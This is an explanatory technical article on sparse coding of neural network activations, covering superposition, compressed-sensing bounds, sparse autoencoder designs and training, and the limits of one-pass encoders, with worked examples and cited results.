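# Sparse coding of neural network activations, and how the resulting features are compared across models and with human concepts

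## What it means to break activations into features

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Sparse coding rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which an algorithm learns from many examples. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a wheel in a photograph. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

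### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every image or every token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each position in the vector is a neuron, so a layer with M neurons represents each image or token as a point in an M-dimensional activation space.

The obvious way to start is to interpret one neuron at a time, and this sometimes works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments on the Pythia family of language models in which single neurons in the middle layers detected French text or program code. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Even a neuron with a clear meaning may therefore have little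 effect on a larger network's predictions.

Many neurons have no such clear meaning because they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also alter the network's behaviour for each concept. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts, even if no human language has a name for it.

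A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement exactly. A more consequential possible cause is that the layer has more features than neurons.

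### Superposition

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are neurons, along directions that overlap. The usual model of it is linear. Feature number i has a fixed direction aᵢ in activation space and, on a given input, a strength zᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector y is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N = Az

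The matrix A has the N directions as its columns and one row for each of the M neurons. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) say in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that a representation is in superposition when it has this form and M is smaller than N. Shi and colleagues also require that some procedure can recover the features to within a stated error. Without that requirement, the term would cover directions arranged so badly that no procedure could separate the features.

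An M-dimensional space has room for at most M directions at right angles to one another. If N features are each assigned a direction and N exceeds M, some directions must overlap, so a reading along one picks up traces of others. This effect is called interference, and whether it does harm depends on how many features are active together.

A neuron can encode two features in its activation y = z₁ − z₂, where each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 is ambiguous because the features could be both absent or both present. If each feature appears independently on a fraction p of inputs, reading 0 as "both absent" is wrong on a fraction p² of inputs, or one in 10,000 at p = 0.01. Shi and colleagues calculate that a readout that sets negative values to zero explains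 a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% here. A purely linear readout never explains more than half, however rare the features are. So a neuron may encode a feature even if a linear test fails to find it.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a case with three features in two dimensions. They assign red, green and blue to three directions 120 degrees apart:

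- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands on the same point, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out, so no readout can distinguish the two. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one combination of strengths, but the plane can no longer represent mixtures of all three, such as salmon or white. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, superposition works when there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

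Superposition in real networks is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic, showed that small networks trained on artificial features came to store more features than they had dimensions as the features became sparser. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Neither polysemantic neurons nor the success of a sparse dictionary proves it. Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when every feature could have its own neuron, and sparse dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

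### The sparse coding problem

In a trained network nobody knows A or z. Researchers can only record activation vectors, written x from here on, and try to work backwards. Sparse coding does this by looking for a dictionary D and, for every recorded x, a code z such that x is close to Dz and z is mostly zero. The columns of D are guesses at the true directions, and the entries of z are guesses at the true strengths. A standard way to write the objective, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, also use, is to minimise

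Σᵢ ( ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − Dz⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ‖z⁽ⁱ⁾‖₁ ), with every column of D of length 1.

The sum runs over the recorded activation vectors. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error, and its second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, weighted by the constant λ. The aim is to keep the number of non-zero entries small, but that number jumps as entries reach zero and is hard to optimise, so the sum of absolute values is used instead. Column length is restricted because otherwise multiplying a column by ten and dividing its coefficients by ten would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut their penalty to a tenth.

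In the colour example, every code of the form (1/3 + t, t, t) reconstructs the point (1/3, 0) without error, so these codes differ only in their penalty. Dark red has the lowest absolute sum of them all, 1/3, compared with 7/3 for salmon, so it gives the lowest value of the objective among these codes.

Classical algorithms alternate between finding the codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. Finding the codes this way for billions of activation vectors takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to predict each vector's code in one pass.

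The idea is much older than its use on language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field split natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Barez and colleagues present this result alongside parallel work in signal processing on overcomplete dictionaries, which have more entries than the signal has dimensions. Researchers later applied sparse methods to word vectors, the lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words, and human raters found the sparse versions easier to interpret. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a 2018 study that broke the vector for "tie" into several parts, the most important of which were close to words for clothing and for competition records. In 2021 researchers extended sparse coding to transformers, the architecture of today's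 language models, by applying it to the language model BERT. SAEs followed in 2023, and Klindt and colleagues describe a surge of publications since then.

### How many neurons are enough

It may seem hopeless to recover 10,000 strengths from a few hundred activations. Ordinary algebra needs as many equations as unknowns, and with fewer there are infinitely many solutions. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, supplies the way out: nearly all of those solutions have many non-zero entries, so if one knows that the true list is sparse, there may be just one candidate left. Each neuron counts as one measurement, a weighted sum of all the feature strengths. With K features active out of N, recovery succeeds with high probability when the number of neurons satisfies

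M > C · K log(N/K)

where C is a constant that depends on the setting. The matrix A must also roughly preserve the distances between sparse vectors, so that two different sparse lists never land on nearly the same point. Mathematicians call this the restricted isometry property. Matrices filled with random Gaussian numbers have it with high probability at the widths in the formula. The three colour directions show that spreading the directions out is not enough by itself, since they are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be and still cancel when all are active.

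For N = 10,000 features with K = 10 active, the formula gives 10 × ln(1,000), or about 69 dimensions before the constant. Other values show what drives the number:

| Features (N) | Active at once (K) | K ln(N/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,303 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of features adds only 46 dimensions, while a tenfold increase in how many are active multiplies the number of dimensions needed by almost seven. The logarithm comes from counting the possible sets of active features. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000, and specifying one choice of K features out of N takes on the order of K log(N/K) bits. Shi and colleagues note that the formula for dimensions has the same form, but warn against equating the two because dimensions and bits are different quantities.

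People often overlook two conditions of this guarantee when they apply it to neural networks. First, compressed sensing assumes that A is known, whereas sparse coding has to estimate it from the activations. Separate theorems give the conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Second, the guarantee applies to a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input. If the decoder is instead one fixed linear map that must recover every possible combination of K active features, the required width grows nearly with K² instead of K, according to results that Shi and colleagues collect.

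Such limits arise because feature directions overlap. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 10,000 feature directions of length 1, the largest overlap between two directions is at least about 0.03. Suppose an arrangement achieves this minimum and every feature is either 0 or 1. When ten features are active, the reading is at most 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 along an absent feature's direction and at least 1 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.73 along an active feature's direction, so a threshold of 0.5 always separates the two. With 20 active features, these bounds become 0.6 and 0.43, and no threshold is guaranteed to work. Interference is typically smaller than in the worst case because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel. For this kind of threshold readout with M neurons and N features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that suitable directions tolerate about √M active features in the worst case, and about M/log N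 with high probability when the active features are random (both up to constants).

### What the method assumes

Breaking activations into features assumes that the features add up linearly. Klindt and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The activation vectors of the first two summed to roughly that of the third, and the same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, a small sample, the effect was statistically significant in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. Klindt and colleagues also describe a case that plain addition cannot handle. "A blue triangle and a red square" contains the same four concepts as "a blue square and a red triangle", so if the network only summed them, the two scenes would get identical vectors. Some quantities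 also do not fit on a single line. In the language models that researchers have examined, days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, although researchers dispute whether such a circle is one feature or several correlated ones squeezed together. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right given this evidence.

The next assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. If too many are active, different combinations produce the same activation vector, and no decoder can tell them apart. Nobody can directly check K, the number of active features, in a language model, because counting them requires knowing what the features are.

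The dictionary must also be large enough, because one with fewer columns than there are features has to omit or merge some of them. The true number of features is unknown, so researchers choose the dictionary's width, which is not a measurement of that number. According to Shi and colleagues, the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, include the caveat that 30 million dictionary entries would not establish that there are 30 million features.

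An SAE trained on activations that violate the assumptions still returns a dictionary and may reconstruct the activations well. Low reconstruction error therefore cannot show whether the dictionary has found the network's own features, so researchers look for outside points of comparison.

### Comparing features

"Feature alignment" is the common name for comparing features, and it covers three questions. The first is whether a second dictionary, trained on the same activations from another random start, recovers the same directions. The second is whether a different network has counterparts of the features. The third is whether a feature matches a human concept, given inputs that people have labelled.

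Cosine similarity compares two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Any two of the colour directions above have a cosine of −1/2. Correlation (in full, Pearson correlation) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting from each its own mean:

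corr(u, v) = cos(u − ū, v − v̄)

Subtracting the mean can turn a high similarity into a negative correlation. Suppose two dictionary entries have strengths (5, 5, 5, 6) and (5, 5, 6, 5) on the same four inputs. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because both lists are mostly fives, but their correlation is −0.33 because each rises where the other does not.

Which measure to use depends on what the two sides have in common. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same network share an activation space, so the cosine between their directions is easy to interpret. Different networks have separate activation spaces. Their layers may differ in width, and even at equal width, neuron 7 in one need not correspond to neuron 7 in the other. Liu and colleagues show that two networks with identical features z but different matrices A can look quite dissimilar when their raw activations are compared.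 Researchers can instead give both networks the same inputs and correlate the strengths of two features across those inputs. They can also correlate a feature with a human concept by replacing the second feature's strength with a label of 1 or 0 for each input.

A good result on one of these comparisons does not imply a good result on the others. A direction can appear in every training run but match no concept that anyone has labelled. Shi and colleagues caution that even a feature that matches its verbal description may play no part in what the network computes.

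## Training a sparse autoencoder

All of these comparisons start from a trained dictionary, and the training settings affect which directions it contains. Researchers record activation vectors at a chosen place in the network and rescale them. They then choose the dictionary's size and how few of its entries may be active at once, train the sparse autoencoder and inspect the result.

### Choosing and preparing the activations

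A transformer's residual stream carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, and both add their outputs to the stream. Researchers can train an SAE on the stream or on either of the two outputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They chose the stream because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected this choice to lessen the problem of features spread over several layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

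Public collections of SAEs often cover every layer of a model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of five Gemma 3 models from Google. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction damaged the models' predictions more than replacing either of the other two. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the attention outputs were instead the hardest to replace in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A training site that works well in one model family may therefore work less well in another.

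The activations come from running the model on a large amount of text, preferably text like its training data. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues had the model answer real user prompts and continued training the existing SAEs on those conversations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of their collection, describes more than 400 SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

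Raw activation vectors can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers, so researchers divide them by a constant. McDougall and colleagues choose the constant so that the average squared length is 1, while Templeton and colleagues choose it so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions. This choice affects how strongly a given λ enforces sparsity. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the sum of the strengths by only 10, so the same λ would enforce sparsity a tenth as strongly. After training, the constant can be built into the SAE's weights so that the SAE accepts raw activations.

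A few activation vectors may still be far longer than the rest. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on Alibaba's SAEs for its Qwen models, describes removing these vectors before training because they make the reconstruction error unstable. In two of the models, they occurred mostly at the first token of a text.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE computes a code z from an activation vector x and then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

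z = f(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W has one row for each latent, and the decoder matrix D is the dictionary, with one column dᵢ for each latent. The vector b shifts the activations before encoding and shifts them back afterwards, and c holds one adjustable constant per latent. The numbers W(x − b) + c are the pre-activations. The function f sets most of them to zero, and in the original design it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

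‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

This is the sparse coding objective from before, except that an encoder now computes the codes. The strengths need no absolute-value signs because ReLU makes them non-negative.

For example, suppose b and c are zero and the rows of W are the three colour directions for red, green and blue. Dark red, the point (1/3, 0), gives pre-activations of 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6, which ReLU turns into the correct code, (1/3, 0, 0). For a mixture of red and green, each with strength 1/3, the encoder returns only 1/6 for each, because a single pass cannot always correct for overlapping directions.

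As in the original objective, longer columns would lower the penalty by allowing smaller strengths. McDougall and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each column to length 1 after every update. They also remove the part of each gradient that points along the column, since it would only change the length. Templeton and colleagues instead let the lengths vary and multiply each strength by its column's length in the penalty. A latent with strength 2 and column length 1 then gets the same penalty as one with strength 0.2 and column length 10. Unit length also makes strengths comparable between latents, so it remains useful in designs without a penalty on strength.

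Each training step takes a batch of vectors, often 4,096, computes their codes and reconstructions, and adjusts W, D, b and c by gradient descent. The language model does not change. McDougall and colleagues start with W as the transpose of D, as in the colour example, and then update the two separately. They raise λ gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

### Ways of enforcing sparsity

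The L1 penalty, the sum of strengths in the loss above, is easy to optimise and lets the number of active latents vary from input to input, but it makes the strengths too small. If a latent has the right direction and a true strength of a, and the autoencoder assigns it strength z, its loss is (a − z)² + λz. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, slightly better than the 0.20 at the correct value z = 1. For the same λ, the minimum for other strengths is at a − 0.1, so a true strength of 0.2 is halved and any below 0.1 becomes zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this shrinkage bias in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, and several later designs are meant to remove it.

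A Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength. Each latent computes a gate value g and a magnitude m, and its strength is

z = ReLU(m) if g > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g. In the example above, it would reduce g to 0.9, but the gate would stay open and m could still be 1. The gate is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent gets no signal through it. Gated SAEs therefore add a loss term for reconstructing x from the gate values, using a frozen copy of the decoder. This second reconstruction adds computation to every training step.

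JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. For the single latent with λ = 0.2, the loss is now 0.2 at the correct answer z = 1 and 1 at z = 0, and shrinking z below 1 does not reduce the loss. The latent stays active at full strength whenever a² exceeds 0.2, which means a strength above about 0.45. As with the gate, the derivative needed to train the thresholds is zero, so training uses a straight-through estimator, an approximate gradient that treats the step as if it had a small width.

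McDougall and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, rather than the count itself, so they don't have to search for the λ that gives the sparsity they want. They chose JumpReLU because it had reconstructed slightly better than the alternatives at the same sparsity in earlier tests. Shi and colleagues point out that each latent's threshold is also independent of the other latents and of the rest of the batch.

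TopK uses no sparsity penalty. It keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so no term in the loss reduces activation strengths, and researchers can directly choose L0, the average number of active latents. But K is the same for every input. With K = 64, a token with five features and a token with two hundred both get 64 latents.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit of K latents per vector to an average of K across a batch. Suppose two activation vectors have the pre-activations (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0.5), and K is 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first vector and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six numbers, so the first vector gets three latents and the second gets one. A token's code then depends on the other tokens in its batch, so users normally switch to a fixed threshold after training.

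Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, can use any of these rules but change the loss. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, for example from the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The early latents must reconstruct x reasonably well by themselves, which favours general features, and later ones can add detail. This counters absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Shi and colleagues report that on Google's Gemma-2-2B, an absorption score for first letters of words fell from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training (Google DeepMind, 2025).

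Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction. It equals 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation vector. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares four of the designs on GPT-2 Small with about 32 active latents per token:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Duplicated latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31 | 0.87 | 161 | 6 |
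| TopK | 32 | 0.89 | 27 | 0 |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 0.90 | 17 | 0 |
| Matryoshka | 32 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction scores lie within three points of one another, and the ReLU score alone varied by about two between runs. The designs differ much more in how many latents duplicate another or never activate (dead latents). These results come from a single small model. Shi and colleagues found conflicting reports on whether Gated or TopK SAEs have more dead latents, in studies that also differed in dictionary width, reconstruction measure and methods for reviving latents. The evidence does not support a general ranking of the designs. The L1 penalty may still be useful despite shrinkage, since dictionaries trained with it tend to reproduce their most influential latents better after retraining.

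### Dictionary size and number of active latents

Computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed compute budget, using more latents means training for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs with different combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss at each budget. This lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in the amount of computation. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, at least over the range they tested, and they used this trend to plan their largest run.

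The method finds the settings that give the lowest training loss, which is a proxy for dictionary quality. Templeton and colleagues used it because, with λ set to 5, dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. They had little confidence that it was the best measure.

No comparable rule fixes the number of active latents, so public collections offer several settings. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries with about 16,000 to one million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. He et al. compared L0 values of 80 and 160 on Qwen3-1.7B. The higher value generally preserved more of the model's performance but made little difference to explained variance, so tuning by explained variance alone would have missed the benefit. Dictionary size and sparsity also affect whether a broad feature splits into narrower ones and whether retraining produces the same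 latents.

### Training against the model's output

An activation vector may contain a lot of variation that hardly affects the model's predictions, and a reconstruction loss still rewards an SAE for capturing it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained SAEs against the output of the model. They put the reconstruction x̂ in place of x, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The measure of difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The loss was

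KL(new output, original output) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

This loss allows the SAE to reach the right output by the wrong route, through computations in later layers that the original model does not use on that input. A further version of the loss adds the squared differences between the new and original activations at all later layers. Braun and colleagues trained all the versions on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 latents and about 410 million tokens, and picked out three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

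| Training target | L0 | Latents still alive | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An SAE trained on the output alone matched the ordinary SAE's performance with fewer than half as many active latents. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably close the gap. A case study that Shi and colleagues summarise suggests that some of the extra latents cluster around one high-variance direction, where the ordinary SAE had 593 latents and the SAE trained on the output and later activations had two.

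The SAE trained on the output alone reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than the ordinary SAE did, which suggests that the model was computing its predictions differently. Adding the later activations to the loss largely closed this gap. Training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because each step requires running the rest of the model.

A cheaper compromise is to train on the activations first and bring in the output only for a short final phase. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs with the loss

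(E + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), where α = E / KL

Here E is the squared reconstruction error. The factor α, which training treats as a constant, rescales the KL term to the size of E, so β alone sets their relative weight. With β = 1, the two terms contribute equally to the loss, even if the raw error is 0.5 and the raw divergence is 0.01.

The ordinary loss is the natural choice for describing what the activations contain. A loss that includes the model's output is more relevant for finding which features drive its predictions, as long as someone also checks the later layers.

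### Published runs

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They used ReLU with an L1 penalty and trained dictionaries of three sizes. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. They counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens.

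| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Latents still alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last step made the dictionary eight times as large but gave only about 4.3 times as many working latents. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer directions available for comparison than its total number of latents.

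Open releases now cover many more layers with much smaller dictionaries. Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, provides 544 SAEs, covering every layer of seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. They are TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream, with K set to 50 or 100. Most have 32,000 to 80,000 latents, 16 times the dimension of the stream, and the widest have 128,000. According to the report, almost all of the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents at the end of training. Its description of the training gives neither the number of tokens nor the share of variance explained, and the low number of dead latents is weak evidence of how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations.

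He and colleagues trained a separate collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. These SAEs have 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160, and were trained on between 5 and 9 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset. Public data makes the runs easier to repeat than those of Qwen-Scope, which used Alibaba's in-house data. When their paper came out in June 2026, they planned to release the weights in the following months.

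A much smaller project shows why the usual figures need to be read together. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports on SAEs with 10,240 latents for three layers of a protein model, a network trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text:

| Layer | Tokens processed | L0 | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 billion | 335 | 92% | 5.7% |
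| 4 | 1.02 billion | 252 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.51 billion | 727 | 96% | 1.6% |

The dead shares here count latents that were inactive over the last 100 training steps. At layer 6, the SAE uses an average of 727 active latents (its L0) to describe activation vectors with only 320 dimensions, so its excellent reconstruction is less impressive than it looks. The active latents are a small fraction of the dictionary, but compressed sensing guarantees recovery only when the active features are far fewer than the neurons. The token counts also include many repetitions, since the run for layer 2 went through its training set about 170 times.

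### Inspecting the result

Researchers usually inspect a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their largest dictionary that activates on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Before reading examples, it makes sense to check for three failures that show up in the training statistics.

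**Dead latents.** A latent that never activates receives no gradient through its encoder weights, so it cannot move to a more useful direction. Published rates of dead latents depend on how many tokens a latent must stay inactive for to count as dead. Templeton and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens. Braun and colleagues used 500,000, and this shorter window would more often count a rare but working latent as dead.

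In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) asked why the same settings produced almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the mean of the activations. Suppose one neuron has a value near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that neuron is −0.01 receives a constant −10 from it, which the other neurons can hardly ever overcome, so the latent never activates. A weight of +0.01 contributes +10 and makes the latent active on every input. Many latents are therefore dead or permanently on before training begins.

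The share of latents that start dead depends on γ, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a ReLU SAE tested on 100,000 inputs, Simon and colleagues derive an initial death rate of Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. More latents start dead with TopK because a latent must also rank among the k most active on at least one input. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives about 98%, and they also measured 98% on AlphaFold3 at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

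Subtracting the mean from the activations before training cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model. The vector b in the SAE can learn the mean by itself, but this takes too long when γ is high. After two million steps, 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

The mean cannot explain every case. Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on the same layer, with the same γ, and the share of dead latents still rose from 2% to 65% with size. Researchers have several ways to revive latents that die for other reasons:

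- Resampling gives a dead latent a new direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that runs every 1,000 steps, picks out latents that have fired fewer than five times since the last check, and points each towards the input with the largest reconstruction error in the current batch.
- An auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the 256 dead latents with the highest pre-activations take part in this, and at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints. Qwen-Scope's SAEs use an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32.
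- Ghost gradients similarly send a training signal through a reconstruction made from dead latents.

Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helps latents that TopK excludes because others have larger pre-activations, but does little for those whose pre-activations are always negative. It is therefore sensible to try subtracting the mean first when γ is high.

**Latents that are almost always on.** A latent that fires on most inputs does little to distinguish them. The example with the large neuron shows one cause, which subtracting the mean removes. McDougall and colleagues also penalized latents that fire too often, and a strong penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. In one of their models, latents that fired more often scored slightly lower on an automated interpretability test, which gives some support for the penalty.

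**Poor reconstruction.** Low explained variance is easy to notice, and the usual responses are to allow more active latents, enlarge the dictionary or train for longer. But reconstruction can also be poor when explained variance is high. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. In this model, a few extremely large activations put nearly all the variance along one direction, leaving only about 0.11% for all the others. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the remaining variance, which is only about 0.04% of the total.

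Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler and sometimes enough. It lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Published dictionaries can have a milder form of the problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of the variance is about 2.1 times as large when the dominant direction is left out.

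## Solving for the sparse code instead of predicting it

A dictionary with the right directions is of little use if the encoder assigns the wrong strengths to them. In the colour example, the encoder returned strengths of 1/6 each for a mixture of red and green when the true strengths were 1/3. Classical sparse coding instead keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the best code separately for each activation vector. Statisticians call the encoder's approach amortised inference, because the computation spent on training the encoder once is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the amount by which the encoder's codes fall short of the best ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

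### What one pass cannot compute

More training would not rescue the colour encoder. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the red, green and blue directions, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that one or two colours are present, each with strength 1. The latent for red computes ReLU(w · x + c), and it should output 1 when red is present and 0 when it is absent. The three inputs that contain red require:

- at d₁: w · d₁ + c = 1
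- at d₁ + d₂: w · d₁ + w · d₂ + c = 1
- at d₁ + d₃: w · d₁ + w · d₃ + c = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w · d₂ = 0 and w · d₃ = 0. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two non-parallel directions, so w = 0 and c = 1. The latent then outputs 1 on every input, including pure green (d₂), where it should output 0.

An optimiser can solve all of these cases. As with dark red earlier, the codes that reproduce an activation vector differ only by the same amount t added to every strength. The true code z has at least one zero entry, so adding a negative t to it would make a strength negative, while adding a positive t would raise the sum of the strengths by 3t. The non-negative code with the smallest sum is therefore always the true one.

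O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this failure. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Up to K of the N features can be active, in any combination, and K is at least 2.
- The network maps the N strengths linearly to M neurons, with M smaller than N.
- This map has the restricted isometry property, and M is at least K log(N/K), so compressed sensing can recover the codes.
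- The encoder is a single linear map followed by a nonlinear function, which is ReLU in the proof.

Under these assumptions the amortisation gap cannot be zero. The proof extends the subtraction above. The encoder's pre-activations for N inputs with one active feature each form an N × N table. For the codes to be correct, the diagonal must hold the true strengths and no other entry can be positive. The codes must also be correct for inputs with two active features, whose pre-activations are sums of two rows, so every entry off the diagonal must be zero. The table then has rank N. But the pre-activations are linear functions of only M neurons, so the rank is at most M, which is a contradiction because M < N.

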